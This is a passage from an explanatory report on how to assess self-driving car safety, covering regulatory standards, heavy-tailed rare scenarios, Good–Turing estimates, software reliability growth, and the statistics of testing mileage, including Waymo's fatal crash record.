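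*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) compares results on a hidden set of these situations. Two of the ten best published methods, SimWAM and FROST-Drive, scored 7.84 and 7.856 out of 10. Each score is an average across eleven categories of situation, so a good score could hide a poor result in one category. The validation set has only 478 scored frames, or about 43 per category, which is few for situations that researchers chose because they were unusual. The test is also "open-loop", meaning that the network proposes a path but does not drive it, so other road users never react to the plan and a small mistake cannot grow into a large one. The scores are useful for comparing methods, but they cannot be converted into a probability of crashing.

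*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, states that networks trained by imitation remain brittle in rare, dangerous situations because they have few examples to learn from and a limited understanding of causes. Nvidia designed its system to compensate by producing a written explanation with each path. Its training examples link driving decisions to their causes, so a network might learn that a car slowed down because a cyclist was about to pull out, and apply the same reasoning to a child on a scooter.

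After a further stage of training by trial and reward, the quality of the system's reasoning rose by 45%, and the consistency between its reasoning and its actions rose by 37%. These are large improvements, but neither measures how safely the system drives. The quality of the reasoning was judged by another AI model, which may make some of the same mistakes as the system, and a car can act consistently with faulty reasoning.

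Examples also depend on the car that recorded them. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* explains that researchers who tried a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, on Waymo's dataset had to convert the images to suit the model's camera arrangement and adapt the model's planned paths to Waymo's vehicle. A company that changes its cameras or vehicle may have to convert or replace some of the examples that form its implicit specification.

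Developers can combine examples with written rules. Censi and colleagues suggest letting a car learn how much room local drivers leave when they pass an obstacle, while fixed safety rules keep the highest priority in the rulebook. A program could also use the RSS formula to reject any learned path that follows another car too closely. This limits the effect of bad examples, provided the software has detected the other car and the assumed braking rates are right.

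### The careful and competent driver

Courts have never had a complete list of driving situations either. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that Britain's legal benchmark for human drivers is the "careful and competent" driver. The Automated Vehicles Act applies the same benchmark to software. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* says the Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024. It requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles, intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and improve road safety in Great Britain.

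The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft of this statement, published on 17 June and open for comment until 9 September. The draft sets the minimum at the level of careful and competent drivers, which the department considers higher than the average because the average includes people who drive drunk or distracted.

A standard like this covers exploding manholes without mentioning them, because a careful driver would slow down. But it is hard to define, and no clear definition emerged when the government asked for evidence in 2025. Most respondents described behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, braking smoothly and understanding hand signals. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority has proposed the more concrete standard of a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

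The department considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a car has met such a target, accident rates differ between types of road, and the results would be available only after the cars were in use. The draft instead has ten principles about behaviour. For example, self-driving vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards early, behave predictably, interact safely with emergency services, and recognise the limits of their operating domain.

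The draft does not rank these principles. When the ambulance is stuck behind a driverless car, the principle about traffic law seems to favour staying behind the solid line, while the one about emergency services may favour crossing it.

A draft United Nations regulation sets almost the same standard. It requires an automated driving system to deliver safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The UN's vehicle-regulation forum voted for the text on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. UN News (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month, but a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still describes the text, Regulation 185, as a draft. It becomes binding only if no more than one-fifth of the participating countries object within six months,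 so the earliest date is the end of January 2027.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports from the forum's meetings that the regulation relies less on fixed tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's management of safety, monitoring of cars in service, and a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough). One firm restriction, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, is that a system cannot rely on learning that changes it while it drives. The car on the road is therefore at least the one the manufacturer assessed.

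Manufacturers will have considerable freedom to interpret the standard. A proposed amendment to the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls the competent and careful driver a "general concept". Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no approach would be considered better than another. One company might compare its car with a mathematical model of a good driver, while another might use a set of behaviours like Britain's.

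The forum will not vote on the guidance before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the guidance may arrive after the regulation takes effect. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the working group has postponed some topics, including rules for remote assistance and a common vocabulary for describing operating domains. Without that vocabulary, two companies could describe the limits of their cars in ways that are difficult to compare.

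### Known and unknown scenarios

The car industry's own standard on gaps in the specification, ISO 21448, accepts that engineers begin with an incomplete list. It divides scenarios according to whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car stops for a pedestrian at a crosswalk | Engineers know that low sun blinds the cameras, but have not yet solved the problem |
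| **Unknown** | The car would cope with a bouncing manhole cover, but nobody has tried it | The software ignores the back half of an articulated bus, and nobody has noticed |

Engineers search for scenarios in the bottom right-hand box by analysis, simulation and driving. Once they find one, it moves up to the known hazards, and they can change the software or restrict the operating domain until it is no longer hazardous. They are supposed to continue until the remaining risk is reasonable.

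Koopman and Widen explain that the standard calls a gap in the requirements an "insufficiency of specification" and a technical limitation a "performance insufficiency". A "triggering condition" is the circumstance that turns either into dangerous behaviour. In Tempe, the gap was the missing goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks, and the triggering condition was a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

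General rules, operating limits, examples and standards of conduct can all make the bottom right-hand box smaller. Engineers cannot count what is left in it, but they can record how often their cars encounter unfamiliar hazards. A falling rate is a good sign, but whether it is low enough depends on how many rare hazards remain and how often they occur in total.

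## Why rare situations add up to a large risk

A very large number of situations, each of them rare, can together be common enough to matter. The fourth claim, that the situations developers leave out are too rare to matter, may therefore be true of a single situation but not of all of them together. If a car would meet an exploding manhole once in 100 billion miles, its developers can reasonably spend their time on something else. But the car may meet any of the situations they left out, so the risk depends on how often those situations occur in total. Engineers call these many rare situations a long tail or a heavy tail, because on a graph they trail off to the right of a tall peak formed by the few common ones.

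### Two cars with the same failure rate

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) describes two versions of a car to show how much the number of situations matters. Each version meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its developers drive a billion test miles and fix whatever they find.

In the first version, 100 kinds of surprise each arise once per 100 million miles. The test reveals each kind about ten times. The chance of missing any particular kind is about one in 22,000, so with luck the developers fix them all.

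In the second version there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, and each arises once per 100 billion miles. The total rate is still one surprise per million miles, so the test again produces about 1,000 surprises. But nearly all of them are of different kinds, and they reveal only 1% of the kinds that exist. Even if engineers repair every one perfectly, the other 99% remain, and the car travels 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of one million.

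The second team has made about ten times as many repairs as the first, but its rate of surprises has barely fallen. To halve that rate, it would have to drive about 69 billion miles. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) puts the mileage of New York's whole fleet of 13,437 taxis at about 941 million miles a year. That fleet would need more than 70 years to cover the distance.

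Koopman chose these figures to make the contrast clear and did not measure them. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he concludes that if real surprises have a heavy tail, developers may never reach acceptable safety just by driving the car and fixing each failure. The car would also have to detect new situations and cope with them.

### Estimating the share nobody has seen

A failure rate alone cannot tell the developers which version they have. A tally of how often each kind of surprise turned up can, thanks to a method that Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, as part of their work on the Enigma ciphers. The Good–Turing estimate is:

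chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of surprises

To see why it works, we can pick one surprise at random from the record and pretend it came last. It would have been new only if its kind appears exactly once in the record. If the next surprise resembles the earlier ones, it has about the same chance of being new as the one we picked.

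The table gives the average results for Koopman's two versions, assuming that the developers make no repairs until the end of the test.

| Test miles | Surprises | With 100 kinds: seen once | Estimated chance that the next is new | With 100,000 kinds: seen once | Estimated chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 9 | 90% | 10 | Nearly 100% |
| 100 million | 100 | 37 | 37% | 100 | Nearly 100% |
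| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0 | Nearly 0% | 990 | 99% |

After 10 million miles the two versions are hard to tell apart, but after 100 million they are clearly different. The estimate also works for mixtures. Suppose a billion miles produced 1,000 surprises, of which 50 were each the only one of its kind. Kinds that nobody has seen would account for about 5% of future surprises. If the developers perfectly repaired every kind already seen, the car would travel about 20 million miles between surprises.

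The car industry's own standard, ISO 21448, requires something close to this. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the likelihood of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour must be "sufficiently small". With a heavy tail, that likelihood may be too high even when all the known scenarios look safe. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown hazards could cost more than any company can afford, even if all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the car is safe enough.

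The developers have to include every occurrence of a situation in the tally, whether or not the car handles it well. If they counted only failures, a kind of situation would stay at one occurrence when they repaired the fault after the first failure, and the tail would look heavier than it is. They also have to decide which situations count as the same kind. A child chasing a ball and a child chasing a dog could be one kind or two, and finer divisions produce more kinds seen only once.

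Past surprises also help predict the next one only if it resembles them. Koopman (2025) pointed out in a mailing-list post (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) that any software update or change in the car's surroundings could invalidate previous experience. A record that combines several versions of the software in several cities is therefore a rough guide at best.

### Faults in ordinary software

Ordinary programs also have a long tail of rare failures. Adams's 1984 study of the fault records of IBM's mainframe operating systems found faults that each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use his data to explain why repairs bring smaller and smaller gains. Faults that often cause failures tend to appear first, so engineers remove them first. The remaining faults take longer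 to find, and removing each one improves reliability less.

An invented program with 50 faults shows how this works. Ten of the faults each cause a failure about once in 100 hours, ten once in 1,000 hours, and so on up to ten that each do so once in a million hours. At first the program fails about every 9 hours. If engineers repair each fault the first time it causes a failure, the results are on average:

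| Hours of testing | Faults left | Hours between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 33 | 213 |
| 10,000 | 23 | 2,100 |
| 100,000 | 13 | 22,000 |

From the second row onwards, ten times as much testing makes the program about ten times as reliable. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, report that Adams found this pattern in the IBM systems, and explain it mathematically. The chance that a single fault survives testing falls exponentially, so a program with one fault would improve very quickly. A large program has many faults, and their curves, which fall at different rates, add up to a failure rate of about k/t, where t is the amount of testing and k is a constant. They argue that this is the best developers can expect, and that results will usually be worse.

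Results were worse in a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold.

Even so, this is a much lighter tail than the one in Koopman's second version, because ordinary programs also have some frequent faults. If his developers drove ten billion miles instead of one billion, the distance between surprises would rise only from 1.01 to about 1.11 million miles. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe Adams's result as showing that a small proportion of the faults cause most of the failures. In the invented program, the ten most active faults cause 90% of the failures at first. So Adams's data support the claim that most faults are rare, but they don't show that rare faults make up most of the risk in an untested program.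 After long testing, nearly all the remaining risk comes from rare faults.

A fault that is rare in one place may also be common in another. In Brady and colleagues' own work, when one team had tested a program thoroughly and passed it to another tester, the second tester often found several important faults quite quickly. The first team had removed the faults that its own way of using the program exposed. Similarly, a car that has driven for years in Phoenix may have faults that show up quickly in Pittsburgh.

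### Learning from events that hardly ever happen

Much of a driverless car's software is trained on examples, so rare events cause problems during training, before testing starts. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles* that when dangerous events are scarce, most available data contain very little information about them.

Each training step takes a batch of recordings, calculates how the network's internal numbers should change for each one, and applies the average change. If one recording in a million shows a dangerous event and each batch contains 1,000 recordings, about 999 in every 1,000 batches contain no dangerous event. These batches still change the network, because every calculation includes some random variation, but the network learns nothing about danger from them.

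Liu and Feng quantify this by comparing an average over all recordings with one that sets the contribution of ordinary recordings to zero. They assume that ordinary recordings contribute only random variation, so both methods give the right adjustment on average. If dangerous events make up a share p of the recordings, and ordinary recordings vary as much as dangerous ones, including the ordinary recordings makes the variance (a measure of scatter) at least 1/p times as large. If p is one in a million, developers would need at least a million times as many recordings to estimate the adjustment equally well.

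The obvious remedy is to train only on dangerous events, but it is hard to decide which recordings to keep. According to Liu and Feng, the network needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn from both success and failure. Much of a crash recording may also be useless, since nothing dangerous happens until another driver does something unexpected. The worst events are very scarce, because a car as safe as a human driver would travel about 100 million miles for each fatal crash.

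Koopman compares this to learning about a lottery from the results of a million tickets. The chance of winning the top prize in the American Powerball lottery is about one in 292 million, so the million tickets probably don't include a winner, although the top prize is why many people play. Severe crashes are also rare per mile but account for much of the harm. This is another weakness in the fourth claim, because even if unseen situations cause only 5% of a car's surprises, they could cause a much larger share of the deaths.

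Developers can overcome the curse for a danger they know about by staging or simulating it thousands of times. With a technique called importance sampling, they can make the danger more common in simulation than on real roads, then correct for this in the results. If simulated pedestrians step into the road 1,000 times as often as real ones, each resulting crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash. But Liu and Feng note that the scatter in such estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables. When they wrote, this had mostly limited importance sampling to simple scenarios. The technique also can't test for the 99,000 kinds of surprise in Koopman's second version that nobody has thought of.

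### Whether driving has a heavy tail

Koopman has become more confident that edge cases have a heavy-tailed distribution. In his 2018 slides, he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". In 2026 he wrote that engineers expect such a tail, and that it might be too heavy for developers to catch enough of the rare events. He still presented this as a judgement and gave no measurements. Liu and Feng complained in 2022 that people discussed the "long-tail challenge" without rigorously defining it.

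Lists of strange hazards are weaker evidence of risk than they seem. Czarnecki's catalogue shows that there are many kinds of hazard, but he found them by searching for unusual videos, so the catalogue doesn't show how many miles a car would drive before meeting one.

The failures that led to Waymo's recalls suggest, if anything, the opposite. They involved school buses, flooded roads and closed construction zones, all familiar parts of driving in American cities. The pedestrian in Tempe was also doing something that Uber's supervisors had seen many times. If most failures were like these, the developers would be closer to Koopman's first version, in which a limited number of problems keep coming back. However, a recall requires a defect that somebody can identify and describe, and a repeated failure is much easier to identify than a strange event that happens once. Recalls would therefore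 mostly involve familiar situations even if the tail were heavy.

A Good–Turing tally would give better evidence. If the tail is light, the share of surprises seen only once should fall steadily as the miles accumulate. If it stays near 100%, the tail is heavy. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) put Waymo's total at roughly 100 million rider-only miles, driven with no human driver in the car. If its cars met a surprise about once per million miles, 100 million miles would be enough to distinguish between Koopman's two versions, as the table above shows, but not to rule out a moderately heavy tail. If surprises were ten times rarer, Waymo would need ten times as many miles.

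A more fundamental objection is that many rare situations call for the same few responses. A driver can slow down and keep away from a loose mattress, a runaway shopping trolley or a fallen branch without having seen any of them before. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) sorts driving into 21 behaviours and combines each with different road conditions to produce families of test scenarios. It also suggests labelling a fleet's recordings in the same way, to show which behaviours the cars have performed and in what conditions.

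Koopman's figures show how strong this objection could be. Suppose his 100,000 kinds of surprise fall into 100 groups of 1,000, and a repair for one kind works for its whole group. Each group then appears once per 100 million miles, so the second version now matches the first. The weight of the tail therefore depends on the software as well as the roads, because a car that learns only about mattresses has a much heavier tail than one that learns about objects it should not hit.

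The objection works only if the car notices that it needs one of those responses. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. He might have driven between them, but something looked odd, so he slowed down. Then he realised that the dog was standing on its hind legs because it was straining against a leash he could not see. Slowing down was easy, but it was hard to recognise a reason to do it when each object looked ordinary. He writes that machine learning tends to be overconfident in just these cases.

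The common response can also be wrong or incomplete. The Waymo cars in the flood recall could slow down for standing water and then drive into it. A car that stops for something odd may stop on a level crossing or in front of an ambulance. If it brakes hard for every unfamiliar object, it will also brake for harmless ones, which is why Uber added the one-second delay to its software. Developers also need to know that a repair works for the whole group of situations, and some repairs have failed even in the situation they were meant to fix.

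The objection still means that a long list of possible hazards doesn't refute the fourth claim. Whether the claim holds for a particular system depends on how many of those hazards a single repair or cautious response can deal with, and developers have to find this out for each system. The claim fails as a general assumption because the rarity of each situation doesn't determine the total risk.

### Why larger fleets meet more surprises

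The number of surprises a fleet meets in a day is the miles it drives that day multiplied by the rate of surprises per mile. If the miles grow faster than the rate falls, the daily number rises even though every trip has become safer.

Suppose a company has 100 self-driving cars that each drive 70,000 miles a year, about as far as a New York taxi, and that they meet one surprise per million miles on average. The company would have seven surprises a year. With the same software in a fleet the size of New York's taxi fleet, it would have about 941 a year, or between two and three a day. If its engineers made surprises ten times rarer while the fleet grew to that size, there would still be about 94 a year, or nearly two a week. Each passenger would face a tenth of the earlier risk per mile, but people who follow the news would hear about far more incidents.

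A larger fleet also meets events that a small one would almost never meet. Squair (2018), in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, relayed Koopman's warning that if surprises have a heavy tail, the very rare ones will show up in a much larger fleet. In the second version, a surprise of one particular kind happens on average once every 100 billion miles. The 100 cars would take more than 14,000 years to drive that far, a fleet the size of New York's about 106 years, and a fleet 100 times larger than New York's about a year.

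The same arithmetic applies to human drivers, so a rising number of incidents does not by itself mean the cars are getting worse. Koopman and Wagner count seven critical crashes among New York's taxis in 2015, and ten times as many taxis with equally good drivers would have had about 70. But a driverless fleet usually grows by moving into new cities as well as by adding cars. New streets and customs can bring new kinds of surprise, so the rate per mile may also rise for a time.

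A target for a single vehicle therefore has to account for how many vehicles there will be. Littlewood and Strigini consider the aviation requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours reasonable, even though no aircraft flies for anything like that long. They calculate that a system at that limit would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. In a taxi fleet the size of New York's, a fatal mistake that a car makes once in a billion miles would happen about once a year.

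## How much reliability testing can prove

The fifth claim is that engineers can show a program is reliable before people depend on it. The most direct way is to run it in realistic conditions and count its failures. This works for a modest requirement, such as Sizewell B's one failure in a thousand demands. Road deaths are much rarer, so a self-driving car can travel a very long way without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than a human driver.

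### What a record without failures proves

Suppose the level-crossing program has handled 3,000 trains without a failure, and the trains were a random sample of those it will handle in service. If it failed on one train in 1,000 on average, the chance of no failures in 3,000 trains would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. At any higher failure rate, the chance would be even lower. Engineers therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 1,000.

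The same reasoning gives a general rule for a car:

1. If the failure rate is λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − λ)^n, which is very close to e^(−λn) when λ is small.
2. This chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n.

Any failures during the test raise the bound. It becomes 4.74/n after one failure, 6.30/n after two and 7.75/n after three.

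The rule assumes that the test resembles later use, that the failure rate stays constant and that somebody notices every failure. If no two trains ever arrived together during the test, 3,000 successes would be no evidence about the fault with the single yes-or-no value.

"95% confidence" means that a program with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of such a good record. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that the program being tested is good enough. If a careless company wrote only bad programs, a few would pass the test by luck, and all of those would still be bad.

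### A billion hours without a failure

Aircraft flight control has a much stricter requirement of one failure in a billion hours. Under the rule, testing would need three billion failure-free hours, which would take a single computer about 342,000 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses an example ten times stricter, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one computer would wait 1,141,550 years on average for a failure, or 114,155 years if they tested ten at once. Even with 10,000 computers, the test would take 114 years, and developers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

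Extrapolating from a program's improvement during testing doesn't make the testing short enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the program whose failure rate fell more than 1,000-fold over five repairs, with each repair dividing the rate by about four. At ten inputs a second, the flight requirement allows about three failures in a million billion inputs, and the trend reaches that level after 23 repairs. But engineers can't repair a fault until they find it, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. For the six programs in the original experiment, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

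Testing is more practical for systems that receive inputs infrequently, because engineers can simulate long periods of operation quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could test it to the same standard in 1.32 years. A level crossing with 100 trains a day would need about 42 billion simulated trains, which would take one computer 132 years but 1,000 computers seven weeks. These figures assume that another program can check each result equally quickly.

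A car is more like an aircraft in this respect. It receives new sensor readings many times a second, and a realistic test has to include a street and other road users.

### The miles needed to compare deaths

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time of the study, Google had 55 self-driving cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode.

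A lower level of confidence reduces the distance required. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components, which would require about 64 million miles. But a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would then have a 50% chance of passing.

The distance is much longer if the aim is to show that the car is better than human drivers and it does have some fatal crashes. Suppose its true death rate is 20% lower, at 0.872 per 100 million miles. In five billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the car about 43. The car's total would typically vary by six or seven either way through chance alone, so a difference of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing. Even after five billion miles, the test would have only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock's other figures are just as discouraging:

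| Aim of the test, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time with 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Show a death rate no higher than the human rate, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Measure a death rate like the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement | 11 billion | About 500 years |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% improvement | 215 billion | Nearly 10,000 years |

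The human rate would also change during such a long test. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer. A self-driving car could therefore have a lower death rate than human drivers had when its test began, but a higher one than they had by the time it ended.

A much safer car would need a shorter test. If its death rate were 80% below the human rate, about 580 million miles would be enough. Over that distance, human drivers would cause 6.3 deaths on average, and the car 1.3. The car would pass if it caused no more than two deaths, and would have an 87% chance of passing. Testing for more common events, such as injuries, takes even fewer miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car matches that rate.

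"Driving to Safety" concludes that developers cannot establish a car's safety before release by test driving alone, at least as measured by deaths and injuries. It recommends other kinds of testing, limited pilot services, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

### Deaths in Waymo's 271.3 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, nearly the shortest distance in the RAND study. That took years of public service, so the record can't show what the company knew before people depended on the cars. It could still show whether the cars have caused fewer deaths than human drivers.

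At least two fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymo cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found no fatal crashes in federal reports on Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. The first fatal crash happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, and NBC Bay Area described it as the first involving any driverless car. A human driver ran into an empty Waymo and another car behind it that were stopped at a red light, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*.

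The other fatal crash happened in Tempe in September 2025, at 1:21 a.m. According to Waymo's account to the regulator, reproduced in *NHTSA SGO crash report*, an empty Waymo was slowing down to turn right into a car park and giving way to a pedestrian on the pavement when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner. The rider fell into the road and died after a passing car struck them and drove off.

Waymo reports fatal crashes only in a combined category with crashes that cause serious injuries. It reports 55 fewer crashes in this category than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal. However, Waymo leaves out a crash if it hasn't obtained the police report.

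Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one from October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in a lane. An SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. If they had died, the comparison would probably not have included their deaths.

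The table shows the bounds for different numbers of fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles.

| Fatal crashes | Observed rate per 100 million miles | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2.86 |

With two fatal crashes, the observed rate is about a third below 1.09, but the upper bound is more than twice 1.09. A fleet with a true rate of 1.09 would average about three fatal crashes over this distance and would have two or fewer 43% of the time. The record therefore doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are involved in more or fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

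The 1.09 figure is only a rough benchmark. It counts people killed on all American roads, including freeways, whereas the table counts Waymo cars involved in fatal crashes, mostly on city streets. Counting crashes and counting the cars involved also give different rates. In Waymo's example, two cars each travel 100 miles and then collide, which is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A fairer benchmark would be the number of human-driven vehicles involved in fatal crashes per mile on the same streets. Waymo has published benchmarks for involvement in fatal crashes, but is waiting until its cars have driven more miles before it uses them.

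The available accounts suggest that other drivers were mainly to blame for both fatal crashes. If we count only deaths for which a Waymo was to blame, the total may be zero, which would give a bound of 1.10. But we would then also have to remove blameless drivers from the human figure, which would lower it below 1.09. Waymo would still not have enough miles to show that it was better than human drivers.

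### When the software changes during the test

The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software. The Tempe report, for example, lists the system as "5th Generation ADS, Version 10". The 3/n rule assumes a constant failure rate, but every update can remove some faults and introduce others.

Suppose one version drives 25 million miles without a fatal crash before the next replaces it. Based on those miles alone, the upper bound on its death rate is 12 per 100 million miles, or 11 times the human figure. Even a version with twice the human death rate would have a 58% chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash, so a dangerous update could be replaced before it showed up in the statistics on deaths.

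Waymo defends combining the versions. It points out that researchers do the same when they study automatic emergency braking, sometimes with data from several manufacturers, and that recent miles make up a growing share of its total. This is reasonable for measuring how the service has affected safety so far. Judging whether the next version is safe enough is a separate task, and Waymo says it uses other methods for that, including tests of each new version before release.

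The older miles are still some evidence about the new version, because an update usually leaves much of the car's behaviour unchanged. How strong that evidence is depends on what the engineers changed and how well they understand the effects. They can't get that understanding from the mileage, so any assessment of a new version has to combine test results with other reasons for confidence.

### Adding tests to what engineers already know

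Bayesian statistics combines what engineers know before a test with the record the test produces. Engineers first use their existing knowledge to assign a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities form the prior. They then multiply each probability by the chance that a car with that failure rate would produce the observed record, and rescale the results so they add up to one.

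Littlewood and Strigini showed that running a program without failure adds little confidence if the prior is weak. Suppose engineers start with no preference for any failure rate over another. After n hours without a failure, the chance of another m hours without one is n/(n + m). A program that has run without failure for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting a million. Engineers can be confident about a million hours after such a short test only if they were almost as confident before it.

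In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) reworked the RAND problem in this way, objecting that Kalra and Paddock had ignored everything engineers might know before road testing. A full prior gives an exact probability for every possible death rate, but few people can justify one, and an arbitrary choice may be too optimistic. In the paper's method, conservative Bayesian inference, engineers make only one or two statements about the death rate, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

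For example, engineers might be 90% confident that their car's death rate is at most one-hundredth of the human rate. If the car drives without a death, the least favourable prior puts this 90% exactly at one-hundredth and the other 10% just above the human rate. After n miles, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is:

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Here θ is the engineers' initial confidence, ε is one-hundredth of the human rate, and p is the human rate. With 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the human rate, the formula gives these distances:

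| Initial confidence that the rate is at most one-hundredth of the human rate | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that it is no higher than the human rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

Strong prior confidence cuts the RAND figure of 275 million miles by three-quarters, but weak prior confidence makes the test longer. The engineers also have to begin with confidence in a much stronger claim than the one they want to establish. If they are 90% confident only that the car is no worse than human drivers, the least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability just below the human rate and 10% just above it. Cars with these two rates would have almost identical records, so no amount of driving would raise the engineers' confidence above 90%.

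Conclusions drawn from Waymo's record can depend heavily on the prior. Suppose its cars' fatal crash rate could only be one-tenth of the human rate or twice the human rate. The chance of exactly two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles would be 3.3% at the lower rate and 4.7% at the higher one. Somebody who was 90% sure of the lower rate beforehand should now be 86% sure, and somebody who was 10% sure should now be 7% sure, so they would still disagree almost as much as before. If there had been no fatal crashes, even the second person would now be 97% sure of the lower rate. The example is simplified, and rates between these two extremes fit the actual record better.

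The Bayesian reply is correct that testing doesn't have to supply all the evidence. But somebody then has to justify the prior, and a developer's confidence in its own product isn't a justification. For the level crossing, engineers can point to a short program, a proof and decades of experience with trains. A comparable claim about a large trained network is harder to justify, because its developers may not know how it will respond to an unfamiliar scene.

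### The probability of perfection

Some of the strongest prior claims concern the chance that a program has no faults that could make it fail in use, so that its failure rate is exactly zero. If that chance is 99%, the chance that the program ever fails is at most 1%, however long it runs. A small but nonzero failure rate gives no such guarantee, because even a very rare failure becomes likely if the program runs for long enough.

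Even moderate confidence that a program is perfect can make a failure-free record a better basis for predicting reliability. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) examined this in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*. Suppose engineers give a program a 50% chance of being perfect, and it then runs for 1,000 hours without a failure. Its chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is at least 83%, or at least 97% if the initial chance of perfection was 90%. If the engineers instead start with no preference between failure rates, the chance is 50%.

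These minimums hold for any failure rate an imperfect program might have. A program that fails often would probably have failed in the first 1,000 hours, and one that fails only rarely will probably get through the next 1,000 as well, so the worst case is a failure rate somewhere in between.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) applied the idea to backups in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*. If a complicated main system fails on one demand in 1,000 and its simple backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on the same demand is at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000.

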